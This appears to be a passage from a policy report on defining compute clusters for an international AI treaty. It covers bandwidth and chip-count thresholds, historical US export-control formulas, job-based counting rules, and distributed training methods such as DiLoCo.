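Neither text is in force. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (The White House, 2025). The proposed rule had cited the order as part of its legal authority. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It would have become section 702.7 of the Commerce Department's regulations,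 but in July 2026 that part of the regulations ended at section 702.6 (eCFR, *Title 15*).

### How many chips make 10^20

The number of H100s that reach 10^20 operations a second depends on which operations the inspector counts.

| Method of counting | Operations per second, one H100 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 990 trillion | 101,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1,980 trillion | 50,500 |
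| 8-bit numbers, with sparsity | 3,960 trillion | 25,300 |
| 16-bit numbers, a multiplication and addition counted as one | 495 trillion | 202,000 |

Sparsity lets a chip skip half its multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. Manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed, but developers seldom use the feature in training. The last row reflects the basic step in AI computing, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Engineers normally count this as two operations.

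The executive order didn't specify any of this, so two companies with identical halls could have honestly reported totals that differed by a factor of eight. The 2024 proposal excluded sparsity and counted the combined step as two operations. This rules out all but the first two rows of the table, but the proposal didn't specify which of those to use.

The example treaty's limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents comes to 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second at 16-bit precision, just under the American threshold of 10^20. At that precision, only the rental hall exceeds the American threshold. At 8-bit precision all three sites do, South with 1.2 × 10^20 and North with 1.6 × 10^20. The number format therefore matters as much here as the network rule, so the treaty has to specify the format.

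### Three hundred gigabits of what?

The 2024 proposal doesn't specify whether its 300 Gbit/s threshold applies to one port, one host or a whole link. This rarely matters inside a modern hall, where even a single H100's port exceeds the threshold at 400 Gbit/s. The leased fibre between North and South is harder to classify because it carries 2 Tbit/s as a whole link, but only about 0.27 Gbit/s for each of the 7,500 hosts that hold South's 60,000 chips.

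| What has to exceed 300 Gbit/s | The fibre, measured that way | Are North and South joined? |
|---|---|---|
| A port, if the fibre has five channels | 400 Gbit/s | yes |
| A port, if the fibre has twenty channels | 100 Gbit/s | no |
| The whole link | 2,000 Gbit/s | yes |
| Each South host's share | 0.27 Gbit/s | no |
| Each South chip's share | 0.033 Gbit/s | no |

A rule about ports is the easiest to get round, because the operator can divide the same fibre into more channels without losing anything. A rule about each chip's share of the fibre looks fairer. When all the South chips use the fibre at once, each gets about 33 megabits a second. That is slower than many home internet connections and about 12,000 times slower than the chip's own port.

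But the share per chip understates what the fibre can do, and the speed of the whole link is a better guide to whether two campuses can train together. In the usual arrangement, each campus trains a full copy of the model on its own part of the data. Its chips add up their results over the local fabric, and the two campuses then exchange one combined update. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, the update is 16 trillion bits. The fibre can send it in eight seconds, however many chips produced it. At 300 Gbit/s it would take 53 seconds, and at 25 Gbit/s nearly eleven minutes.

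Drafters should also specify whether a bandwidth threshold counts traffic in one direction or both. Nvidia advertises 900 gigabytes a second for the connections between H100s in one host, which is the sum of 450 in each direction. If the treaty doesn't specify, a seller who wants a link to fall below the threshold can quote the lower figure.

US export officials have already removed this kind of ambiguity from a rule on equipment for joining computers into a larger one. In the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001), the rule applied to "data rates exceeding 1.25 Gbyte/s". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012), it applied to one-way rates of more than 2.0 gigabytes a second "per link". A treaty could set its limit on the total one-way speed of all the links between two groups of chips. That would be equally precise, and would prevent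 operators from avoiding the limit by splitting a fibre into slow channels.

### Formulas for linked processors

The same control list once contained a more elaborate answer to the question of when linked processors are one computer. From the 1990s until 2006, the United States rated computers for export by their "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials rated each processor separately, ranked the processors from fastest to slowest, and added them up with a discount:

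**CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ**

TP is the rating of one processor and C is a coefficient for the strength of its connection. For processors that shared memory, C was 0.75. For those connected only by data channels, it depended on how many processors there were and how fast the channels ran:

| Position in the ranking | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 × k |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 × k |
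| 65 to 256 | 0.45 × k |
| above 256 | 0.30 × k |

The factor k was the total speed of the processor's channels divided by 20 megabytes a second, up to a maximum of 1. So the formula did discount slow links. A hundred equal processors with full-speed channels counted as about 60. If the channels ran at half that speed, the same machine counted as about 30. (The rules exempted processors 2 to 12 from the link discount if each had a rating above 50 MTOPS.)

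The discount soon lost its effect as networks improved. By 2001, the list's threshold for specialised linking equipment was more than 60 times the 20 megabytes a second at which k reached its maximum, so any machine built with such equipment got full credit for its links.

More importantly, under one note, exporters did not add processors together if they were connected by a local or wide area network, or by any connection "implemented by 'software'". They did have to add together processors joined by specially designed hardware. The rule thus covered a supercomputer sold as one machine, but a customer could still buy ordinary computers and wire them together afterwards.

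*Export Controls* (GAO, 2000), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, called the US controls on computer exports ineffective. Computers rated above 28,000 MTOPS needed a licence for countries such as China and Russia, but people had already built clusters rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed none. The report includes a photograph of one such cluster at a research centre in India. It also quotes an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said a home-made cluster was harder to run than to build, because its owners had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Modern schedulers have removed most of that difficulty.

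In 2006 the government replaced the formula with "adjusted peak performance", which adds up the processors' peak speeds on 64-bit numbers after multiplying each by 0.9 for vector processors (a design common in supercomputers of the time) or 0.3 for all others. Link speed no longer affects the result. According to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), the old formula was hard to calculate and failed to separate specialised machines from cheap ones. Experts had suggested replacements since 1999, including some that took more account of memory and network speeds, but the government found that all of them raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

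The new formula kept the old exclusion for local and wide area networks. The government accepted that it couldn't control clusters of ordinary parts, and it chose the new export threshold partly with China's existing clusters in mind. An AI treaty can't make the same concession, because a modern training cluster is many separate hosts on a network.

### A sliding scale

A treaty could still borrow the idea of a discount and count chips on a sliding scale, with full weight at 400 Gbit/s per port. Under a hard threshold of 300 Gbit/s, the owner of the rental hall could slow every port from 400 to 299 Gbit/s and split the hall's 120,000 chips into 15,000 separate clusters. On the sliding scale, the same change would reduce the count only to about 90,000. That is still below the example treaty's limit, and slowing the ports to 333 Gbit/s would be enough to comply. The owner might lose little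 training speed by doing so, but one small adjustment could no longer remove the whole hall from the count.

Long links are a harder test. The old formula looked only at the channels attached to each processor. Every South chip has a 400 Gbit/s port, so it would get full credit for its links however thin the fibre to North was. Drafters could correct this by using each chip's share of the fibre instead. South then adds the following amounts to North's 80,000 chips:

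| Speed per chip that earns full weight | Chips added for South | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 5 | 80,005 |
| 25 Gbit/s | 80 | 80,080 |
| 160 Mbit/s (the old 20 megabytes a second) | 12,500 | 92,500 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 33 Mbit/s | 60,000 | 140,000 |

To put the March run over the limit, the treaty would have to give full weight to any link faster than about 100 megabits a second per chip. At that setting, the scale no longer discounts any link inside a data centre. The scale is based on the mistaken assumption that a chip with half the link speed does half the work. In March, South's chips run at 40 per cent utilisation, the same as North's, because the campuses exchange only one combined update per step.

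A sliding scale therefore seems useful within a site, where an operator might reduce port speeds to avoid a threshold. Between sites, I expect a fixed figure for the whole link to work better. Drafters would also have to drop the coefficients for large numbers of processors, or lower the limit to match, because those coefficients would reduce the rental hall's count from 120,000 chips to about 36,000.

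### When one host fills sixteen racks

MIRI's definition and others like it measure the speed of links "between hosts" and ignore links inside a host. It is clear which links are inside a standard H100 server, but newer machines have no such obvious boundary. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 18 trays in one rack, and each tray runs its own operating system. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads its chips over 12 racks, with switches in another four.

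| Meaning of "host" | NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| A unit with its own operating system | 18 hosts of 4 chips | 48 hosts of 8 chips |
| A rack | 1 host of 72 chips | 12 hosts of 32 chips |
| Everything on the manufacturer's fastest network | 1 host of 72 chips | 1 host of 384 chips |

Under the second definition, an inspector would ignore the links between Nvidia's trays but measure the very similar links between Huawei's racks, so one country's engineers would have to document wiring that the other's could leave out. All three definitions give the same cluster size for each machine, because both internal networks run at several terabits a second per chip and pass any plausible threshold. An NVL72 counts as about 180 H100-equivalents and a CloudMatrix 384 as about 300. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, so it joins more of them to compensate.

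The difference matters when an operator connects many of these machines by links just below the threshold. Each machine then counts as a separate cluster, and the operator's options depend on how large a model fits inside one. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, before counting the intermediate results. An eight-chip H100 host has 640 gigabytes, enough for about 40 billion parameters. An NVL72 has room for about 800 billion, and a CloudMatrix 384 for about 3 trillion. An operator with small hosts has to split a large model across many of them, which requires fast links, while one with CloudMatrix machines can put a whole copy in each and exchange combined updates over slow links, as North and South do.

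A fixed threshold therefore favours whoever builds the largest machines, and machines are getting larger. Huawei announced in 2025 that its Atlas 950 would join 8,192 chips as one machine, with sales from late 2026. Thirteen of these machines would have more than 100,000 chips, and the only question would be whether the links between the machines made them one cluster.

Drafters can avoid defining "host" by treating every chip as a point in the graph and counting a link inside a box like any other. The wiring of an NVL72 and a CloudMatrix would then get the same treatment. This adds little work for inspectors, since they can take the wiring inside a standard product from the manufacturer's documents. To remove the advantage of large machines, the treaty would also need a lower threshold for links between large groups of chips than for links between small ones.

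### The fleet with and without the fibre

The leased fibre decides whether the example fleet has two clusters or three:

| Rule | Clusters | Over the limit of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The fibre counts | 140,000 (North and South), 120,000 (rental hall) | both |
| The fibre doesn't count | 80,000, 60,000, 120,000 | rental hall |
| Executive order's wording | North 80,000, or 40,000 twice if each hall is a data centre; South at most 60,000; rental hall 120,000 | rental hall |
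| Public routers count too, at 100 Gbit/s | all 260,000, with other companies' chips | everything |

The fabric test gives the same totals as a rule based on campuses unless the fibre connects North and South. When it does, the test catches the March run that every place rule misses, but it also counts the two campuses as one illegal cluster for the rest of the year, when they may be doing unrelated work. The owner could end the lease in April to comply, but would then lose all ordinary use of the fibre, such as copying data between the campuses or moving customers during a power cut.

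The rental hall counts as 120,000 chips all year under the fabric test, as it does under the place rules. The discussion of rented chips covers whether a division in software should separate the tenants. Unlike under a place rule, the owner can comply without moving any hosts, by removing the cables between two halves of the hall and running two fabrics of 60,000 chips each. The six tenants lose nothing while each has 20,000 chips, but the June job becomes impossible because no tenant can put 110,000 chips on one fast network. Splitting the fabric therefore removes the capability that the treaty is meant to limit, which a partition wall would not do.

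The fabric test also closes the loophole in the building rule that would let North add eight more halls and connect them all. North would be in breach once the fabric joined more than 100,000 chips, however many buildings they stood in. But cables are easier to move than hosts, and a crew could reconnect the two halves of the rental hall in days or weeks. Inspectors would also face the separate problem of proving that no hidden link exists.

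### Links that are switched off

Suppose the owner of North and South keeps the fibre but switches it off after the March run. If the treaty counts only links in operation, the fleet is one cluster of 140,000 chips for 21 days and two legal clusters for the rest of the year. The owner could also switch the fibre off before each inspection. If the treaty counts every link that exists, then on a strict reading most large data centres near a long-distance cable route would be connected by unused fibre. Telephone companies usually lay far more fibre than they need, because digging the trench costs more than the glass. A single pair of fibres can carry tens of terabits a second, but only with the right equipment at its ends.

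A workable rule could depend on how long a link takes to activate. An engineer can turn on a disabled port in seconds and plug in a loose cable in minutes. Ordering and installing optical equipment for an unused fibre tends to take weeks or months, and digging a new 900-kilometre route could take years. The treaty could count any link that the operator can activate within, say, 30 days using equipment it already has. The leased fibre would then count all year, unless the owner gave up the equipment at one end between runs. A disabled port would always count. A link that runs permanently below its hardware's full speed is a different case that belongs with the combined treaty text.

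The American texts already measure computing power by what machines could do. The executive order used a cluster's "theoretical maximum" and applied to anyone who possessed a "potential" large-scale cluster. Both export formulas treated processors as able to work simultaneously if the manufacturer claimed so in a manual or brochure, so an exporter couldn't lower a computer's rating by promising to run only half of it. A treaty could likewise rate links at the highest speed that the manufacturer's documents give for the equipment at both ends.

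## Chips working on one job

Under the job test, two chips belong to the same cluster if they work together on one computation. Chips 900 kilometres apart on a slow link can therefore be in the same cluster, and chips in the same rack can be in different ones.

The treaty has to specify what "work together" means, and drafters could choose any of these readings:

- the entry reading, in which a scheduler lists the chips under one job;
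- the exchange reading, in which the chips send each other data while they compute, and the data affects what they compute next;
- the model reading, in which the chips all contribute to one trained model.

In a simple training run, the readings all give the same answer, because one scheduler entry covers all the chips, the chips exchange results after every step, and the run produces one model. The answers differ when a developer divides the work, as developers often do for reasons unrelated to treaties.

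The entry reading is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to evade, because the operator writes the entries. An engineer can split a job of 110,000 chips into two jobs of 55,000 by submitting two requests and configuring the two programs to connect over the network. The reading can also count unrelated work as one large cluster, because many schedulers let a user submit a hundred unrelated experiments as one entry.

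The exchange reading depends on what the chips do, so relabelling doesn't change the count. But it needs a maximum time between exchanges. In the example fleet's March run, North and South exchange an update after every step. They could instead exchange one every few hours, using the low-communication methods that the next section covers, or only once, at the end. If the treaty counts chips together when they exchange data at least once an hour, a developer will try to exchange data every 61 minutes so that its chips are counted separately.

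With the model reading, the interval doesn't matter. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one model, and how far back a contribution goes.

### "System" and "training run"

American export law offers a starting point for the job test. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* requires the parts of a system to "operate together to perform a function". Whether chips count as one system depends on which function an official has in mind, so a treaty that borrowed the phrase would have to name the function. If it is training a particular model, North and South are one system in March and two in April. If it is renting out computing power, the rental hall is one system of 120,000 chips all year, although its six tenants have nothing to do with one another.

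A note to the same agency's definition of a supercomputer is narrower. It describes supercomputers as typically having thousands of "closely coupled" cores that a network connects in parallel. This is close to the exchange reading, but the word "typically" means it is not a requirement. The definition also rates a supercomputer by its maximum theoretical capacity, so officials group machines by what they do together and then measure the most that the group could do. A job rule can do the same, counting each chip on the job in full even if it spends 60 per cent of its time waiting for data.

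MIRI's draft treaty defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by gradient-based methods or other kinds of search or learning. Its examples include pre-training (the long first stage on large amounts of data), fine-tuning and self-play. An inspector can use this definition to decide whether a chip is training something, but not which other chips it is training with. The draft also treats post-training, meaning any training after the first stage, as a separate training run, so one model can have several runs. The draft links chips to each other in a different clause, the condition about chips "networked to perform workloads together". That clause isn't limited to training, so it could also cover chips that serve users.

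The rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register in 2024 has a similar gap. It defines a training run as any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power. Under that definition, training a model in ten sessions at ten sites could count as one training run or ten.

European officials have worked out more of the details, though they count operations rather than chips. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and developers of such models have extra duties. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the Act, tells developers to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a narrower test, under which computation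 counts if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

Both are versions of the model reading. Drafters can convert them into a rule about chips by counting a chip whenever its operations would count. This makes measurement easier. The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent in a developer's estimate because operations are hard to measure exactly, whereas the operator knows the number of chips on a job.

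The readings give different results on five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Entry reading | Exchange reading | Model reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that generate practice data for a trainer | together only if the operator submits one entry | together | together |
| Many small runs that compare settings | together only if the operator submits one entry | separate | separate |
| A model begun at one site and finished at another | separate | separate | together, unless the treaty requires work at the same time |
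| Separately trained models, later merged | separate | separate | together, but only once the merger happens |
| Chips that only serve users | together only if the operator submits one entry | together within each copy of the model | not counted |

### Practice data for a trainer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers often split this work between two groups of chips. The generators run the current model to produce attempts, while the trainers adjust the model's parameters and regularly send the generators the updated version.

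The chips that generate training data, or generators, can account for nearly all the computing. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, a ratio of 540 to 1. If an operator divided 110,000 equally busy chips in that proportion, about 200 would be trainers and the rest generators. Under a treaty that counted only the chips that update parameters, the cluster's size would be about 200 chips.

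Under the entry reading, the operator can hide the generators by submitting them as hundreds of small jobs. This doesn't slow anything down, because the generators don't need to communicate with one another. Under the exchange reading, the generators count because they send attempts to the trainers and receive new parameters back. The treaty must follow data through the trainers, as the fabric test follows cables through switches. Otherwise, each generator would count with the trainers but not with the other generators.

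The generators also count under the model reading. Erben and colleagues treat AlphaGo Zero as a clear case for inclusion, because its positions depended on the program's current skill and would have been much less useful to another model. The European Commission includes the work of generating training data even if the developer discards most of the data, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count.

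Opinions differ on whether to count chips that generate training data in advance. Suppose 50,000 chips spend a month writing mathematics problems with an older model, and another cluster then trains a model on those problems. Erben and colleagues would leave out the 50,000 chips because any developer could reuse the problems, although they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission includes the work unless the data is publicly accessible. It makes that exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could therefore reduce its counted compute by publishing the problems. The dispute matters less for a cluster limit, since the 50,000 chips finish before the others start.

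A related case is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. The Commission doesn't add the teacher's training to the student's total. Erben and colleagues also leave it out, but they count the operations that the teacher performs while the student learns from it. This approach seems right for a cluster limit too, because the teacher's training was a separate job and the limit applied to it when it ran.

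### Small runs that compare settings

Before a large run, developers try out different data mixtures, model designs and settings on smaller models. Suppose the tenant in the rental hall uses its 110,000 chips in June for 110 such trials, each on 1,000 chips. The exchange reading gives 110 clusters of 1,000 chips because the trials don't exchange data. The model reading gives the same result because each trial trains its own model. Some search methods copy the best trial's parameters into the others during the search, and the exchange reading would count those trials as one cluster.

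The European texts support this result. The Commission excludes computing, such as exploratory research, that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and Erben and colleagues exclude discarded branches. But MIRI's list counts large searches over settings as training runs if they update parameters. Under that wording, the 110 trials could count as a single run on 110,000 chips.

A treaty that counted only final training runs would leave out most of what three AI companies spent on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training of released models took 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai over slightly later periods. The final runs' share of operations was probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less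 efficiently. The rest of the spending also includes work that the Commission would partly count, such as generating synthetic data.

Leaving the trials out is defensible for a limit on cluster size, because a trial on 1,000 chips can't produce a model that needs 100,000. A treaty that also aims to slow the discovery of better methods would need a separate rule for research. The Commission's wording will also probably become outdated, because it refers to lessons learnt by humans, and an AI system could instead read the results of each trial and choose the next one.

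### Relays and mergers

Instead of training together for 21 days, North and South could take turns. North would train the model on 80,000 chips for 21 days and then send South the parameters. South would continue the training on 60,000 chips for another 21 days. The total is the same 1.0 × 10^26 operations as in March. The campuses have separate scheduler entries and never exchange data while both are computing, so they count separately under both the entry reading and the exchange reading. They count together under the model reading, because all 140,000 chips contributed to one model. The Commission would add the operations from both stages, since it includes the earlier training of any weights that a developer builds on.

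Adding the stages makes sense for a limit on total operations, but not for a limit on cluster size. A cluster limit caps speed, and the relay takes 42 days instead of 21 because no more than 80,000 chips work on the model at any time. Drafters who choose the model reading should therefore count only chips that contribute during the same period, and leave relays to the limit on total operations. The length of that period is part of the problem of counting over time, which time-sharing also raises.

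Merging separately trained models is harder to deal with. Suppose two clusters of 90,000 chips each spend a month training their own copy of a model on different data, and the developer then averages the two sets of parameters. The clusters have no contact during training, so an inspector would find two legal clusters on any day of that month. The averaging takes very little computing, but once it is done, 180,000 chips have contributed to one model at the same time. This breaks the treaty, but the training has already ended before anyone could object to it.

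The European texts disagree about how to count the computing used to train a merged model. The Commission adds up the computing used to train all the merged weights. Erben and colleagues do the same for ordinary merging, except that they count any shared starting model only once. For a mixture of experts, a model with several specialised parts, they recommend counting only the largest of the models that went into it. Ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would then count as 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. They argue that combining models mostly reuses existing abilities. They concede that a developer could hide computing by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had found no evidence that anyone was doing so.

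Treaty drafters cannot be as optimistic, because their limit would give developers a strong reason to try merging models. One solution is to forbid anyone to combine models whose training clusters would together have exceeded the limit. Inspectors would then need to know where a model's parameters came from, as well as which chips were running.

### Chips that answer users

A company that serves a large model to the public runs many copies of it. The chips within each copy exchange data constantly, but the copies work independently. Under the exchange reading, a service with 100,000 chips is therefore thousands of small clusters. Under the entry reading, it could be one cluster or thousands, depending on how the company set up the service. Under the model reading, the chips don't count because they run a finished model rather than train one.

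That changes if the company trains on the answers. A chip that serves a user and a chip that generates attempts for reinforcement learning do the same kind of calculation, but their output goes to different places. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring chips by establishing whether they are running existing AIs or training new ones. An inspector who sorted chips only by the type of calculation would wrongly count the ones that generated AlphaGo Zero's training games as running an existing AI.

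Drafters could count a serving chip as part of a training job if the trainers send it new parameters during the run. This rule would include the generators and leave out chips serving ordinary customers, even if the company later reused some of the conversations. It resembles the second question Erben and colleagues ask, about inputs that depend on the model's current state.

Drafters may also want to ignore minor contributors. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out techniques that together take less than 20 per cent of the total, unless a regulator asks about them. In a treaty with a limit of 100,000 chips, the same allowance would permit almost 25,000 more chips to go uncounted. Erben and colleagues also warn that post-training stages that use very little computation can significantly improve specific abilities. They estimate that one such stage for Tülu 405B, an openly documented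 language model, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's original training.

### The fleet in March and June

The example fleet's largest jobs depend on the reading and, under the entry reading, on how the operator submits the work:

| Work | Entry reading | Exchange reading | Model reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, North and South under one scheduler | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
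| March, North and South with a scheduler each | 80,000 and 60,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| June, the large tenant on one training run | 110,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| June, the large tenant on 110 separate trials | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| June, 10,000 trainers and 100 groups of 1,000 generators | 10,000 at most | 110,000 | 110,000 |

For the rest of the year no job exceeds North's 80,000 chips, so the fleet complies. If the tenant spends its week in June on one training run, the fleet is in breach under the exchange and model readings for 28 days of the year, 21 in March and seven in June.

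The place and fabric tests give the same totals all year. Only the job test shows in which weeks somebody trains a model on more than 100,000 chips.

### The case for following the work

The main argument for the job test is that it directly measures how much computing goes into training an AI model, which is what a treaty limiting clusters is meant to restrict. Distance and cable speed are only indirect signs of that amount. The link between computing and a model's ability is imperfect but well established. In a set of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues cite, those trained with more computing were generally better at predicting text.

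The test is also harder to evade than a distance rule, at least under the exchange and model readings. A developer can get below 100,000 chips on a job only by taking chips off it, which is the treaty's aim. The main exception is merging separately trained models, which usually produces a weaker model than a single run with the same computing.

Defining a cluster by job also restricts bystanders less. The owner of the rental hall can keep all 120,000 chips in one building and on one high-speed network, as long as no tenant uses too many at once. The treaty also doesn't need to set a bandwidth threshold, which advances in engineering could make obsolete within a few years.

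### A huge machine with nothing running on it

The main objection to the job test is that it measures what a set of chips is doing, not what the chips could do if their owner put them all to work together.

A state could build a hall with a million H100s on one fabric and comply with the example treaty by running ten separate jobs of 100,000 chips each, or by leaving the hall idle. It could later break the treaty by running a single job on all the chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, that job would perform 10^26 operations in just under three days, compared with 29 days on the largest legal cluster. An inspector who visits once a month could arrive after the run has finished and the scheduler has returned the chips to their ordinary work.

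One reason to limit clusters is that inspectors can act before training begins. Defining a cluster by job undermines this, because a job exists only while it runs. A limit on training operations has the same weakness.

The owner of such a machine can earn money by using the chips to serve users until the state wants them for something else. Supporters of the test therefore can't assume that the price, some $31 billion for a million H100s at 2025 prices, would deter anyone from building it. A country with a large AI industry will have that much capacity anyway. Prohibiting the capacity would prohibit much of the industry, but drafters who permit it have to accept that a large training run may be only days away.

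The American reporting proposal of 2024 dealt with this by having separate triggers for clusters and training runs. Companies would have had to report any cluster above the capacity threshold, even if no job ever ran on it, and any training run of more than 10^26 operations. A duty to report is much milder than a prohibition, though, and a treaty would have to decide which to apply to clusters above its capacity threshold.

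### Stockpiles and explosions

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, restricts holdings as well as use. Its full title, as given in the BIS glossary, refers to the prohibition of the "Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use" of chemical weapons. A state that stores nerve-gas shells is in breach even if it never fires one, and an inspector who finds the shells doesn't have to prove that anyone planned to fire them. This works because nerve-gas shells have no peaceful use. AI chips have many, and a similar ban on holding them would block those uses too.

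The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) restricted what the United States and the Soviet Union could detonate outside their weapons test sites, but not how many explosives they could own. Both countries were then interested in using nuclear explosives for civil engineering. According to the U.S. Department of State's commentary on the treaty, a peaceful nuclear explosive uses essentially the same technology as a weapon. The negotiators therefore had much the same difficulty as an inspector trying to tell whether a chip is serving customers or training a model.

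They also had to decide when several explosions count as one. No individual explosion could exceed 150 kilotons. Two or more formed a "group explosion" if each followed the last within five seconds and straight lines, each no longer than 40 kilometres, could link all the sites in a chain. The rule that links halls within 500 metres of each other uses the same kind of chain, but without a time limit. The negotiators thus defined joint activity by place and time, regardless of whether the explosions served the same project.

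A group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons. But if the total exceeded 150 kilotons, the state had to carry out the explosions in a way that let the other side identify each one and measure its size. The treaty's protocol allowed the other side to bring its own instruments to the site for this, including a temporary network of seismic stations.

An AI treaty could put the same condition on large machines. The owner of a fabric with more than 100,000 chips could run several smaller jobs on it only if inspectors could identify each job and count its chips. Without that access, the whole fabric would count as one job. The condition would be harder to enforce than in 1976. Instruments in other countries can record the shaking from an underground explosion, but two jobs of 55,000 chips draw about as much power as one job of 110,000 and look the same from outside the building.

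## Training spread over several sites

A developer that can't get enough electricity for all its chips in one place can split them between several sites and still train a single model. In the example fleet's March run, the North and South campuses do this from 900 kilometres apart. Chips lose time whenever they wait for data from the other campus, so the run's speed depends on how much data the campuses exchange and how often.

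### What can cross 900 kilometres

Developers divide the work of training in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, a few chips share the arithmetic of a single layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. Both require chips to exchange data many times within each training step, so they suit chips that are close together. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of fibre, or 4.5 milliseconds to get from North to South. An H100 could perform about 4.5 trillion operations in those 4.5 milliseconds. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), an account of the company's Fairwater data centres, names the speed of light as a key bottleneck and describes packing chips as densely as possible to shorten the distances between them.

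In data parallelism, the arrangement already described for North and South, each site trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data. This works much better over long distances, because the sites only need to communicate over the long link once per step. At the end of a step, each site has a gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, the direction and size of the change indicated by that site's data. The sites average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical. A limit on memory has also been proposed because every site needs a complete copy, and the section on combining the tests covers it.

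Each site has to send somewhat more data as the number of sites grows. If the sites pass data around a ring, each sends 2 × (n − 1) ÷ n times the size of the gradient, where n is the number of sites. That is 1 times the size of the gradient with two sites and 1.75 times with eight.

### Eight seconds on the fibre

Suppose the model in the March run has a trillion parameters. Its gradient is then 16 trillion bits, the same size as the update in the discussion of the fabric test, and the leased fibre carries it in eight seconds. Suppose also that each step takes ten seconds of computing, and that the 40 per cent utilisation assumed for March covers only delays inside each campus. Any time spent waiting for the fibre then makes the step longer.

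| Arrangement | Time per 10 seconds of computing | Days to finish the March run |
|---|---|---|
| North alone, with 80,000 chips | 10 s | 37 |
| Both campuses, exchange at every step, chips wait | 18 s | 38 |
| Both campuses, exchange at every step, sending begins early | 11.3 s | 24 |
| Both campuses, exchange at every step, change made one step late | 10 s | 21 |
| Both campuses, exchange every 50 steps, chips wait | 10.16 s | 21.3 |

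If the chips wait at every step, adding South's 60,000 chips makes training take a day longer than it would at North alone.

A developer can recover most of the lost time by sending the gradient in pieces. Each step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which takes about twice as long and produces the gradient layer by layer. The fibre can start carrying the first layers' results when the backward pass begins, 3.3 seconds into the step, and finish at 11.3 seconds. To avoid any waiting, the developer can let the chips start the next step during the transfer and apply each update one step late. This may make the model worse, because each update is then based on slightly outdated parameters. The March run exchanges data at every step and takes 21 days, so it would have to work this way.

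Exchanging every 50 steps is simpler. The chips compute for 500 seconds and then wait for eight, so they are idle about 1.6 per cent of the time. But the two copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the developer needs a method for reconciling them.

### Letting the copies drift

The oldest such method is local stochastic gradient descent (SGD), named after the standard way of adjusting parameters in small steps. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, and then all the sites replace their parameters with the average.

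Take a single parameter that stood at 10.0 at the last exchange. After 50 steps it is 9.6 at North and 9.8 at South. Local SGD sets it to 9.7 at both. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, treats the movement itself as information. North has moved the parameter down by 0.4 and South by 0.2, an average of 0.3. In general, with M sites:

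**outer gradient = sum over all sites of (old parameters − site's new parameters) ÷ M**

DiLoCo passes this outer gradient to a second optimiser with momentum, which adds part of the earlier changes to the new one. If the parameter also fell at the previous exchanges, it may end up below 9.7. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second optimiser gives a much better model than plain averaging.

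DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak. In the example, the fibre is idle for 500 seconds and then runs at full speed for eight. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different steps. With 50 fragments, one exchanged at each step, the fibre carries 320 billion bits every ten seconds, an average of 32 gigabits a second. The chips also keep computing while a fragment is in transit, and they merge it a step or two later. Such short delays have little effect on the model's quality.

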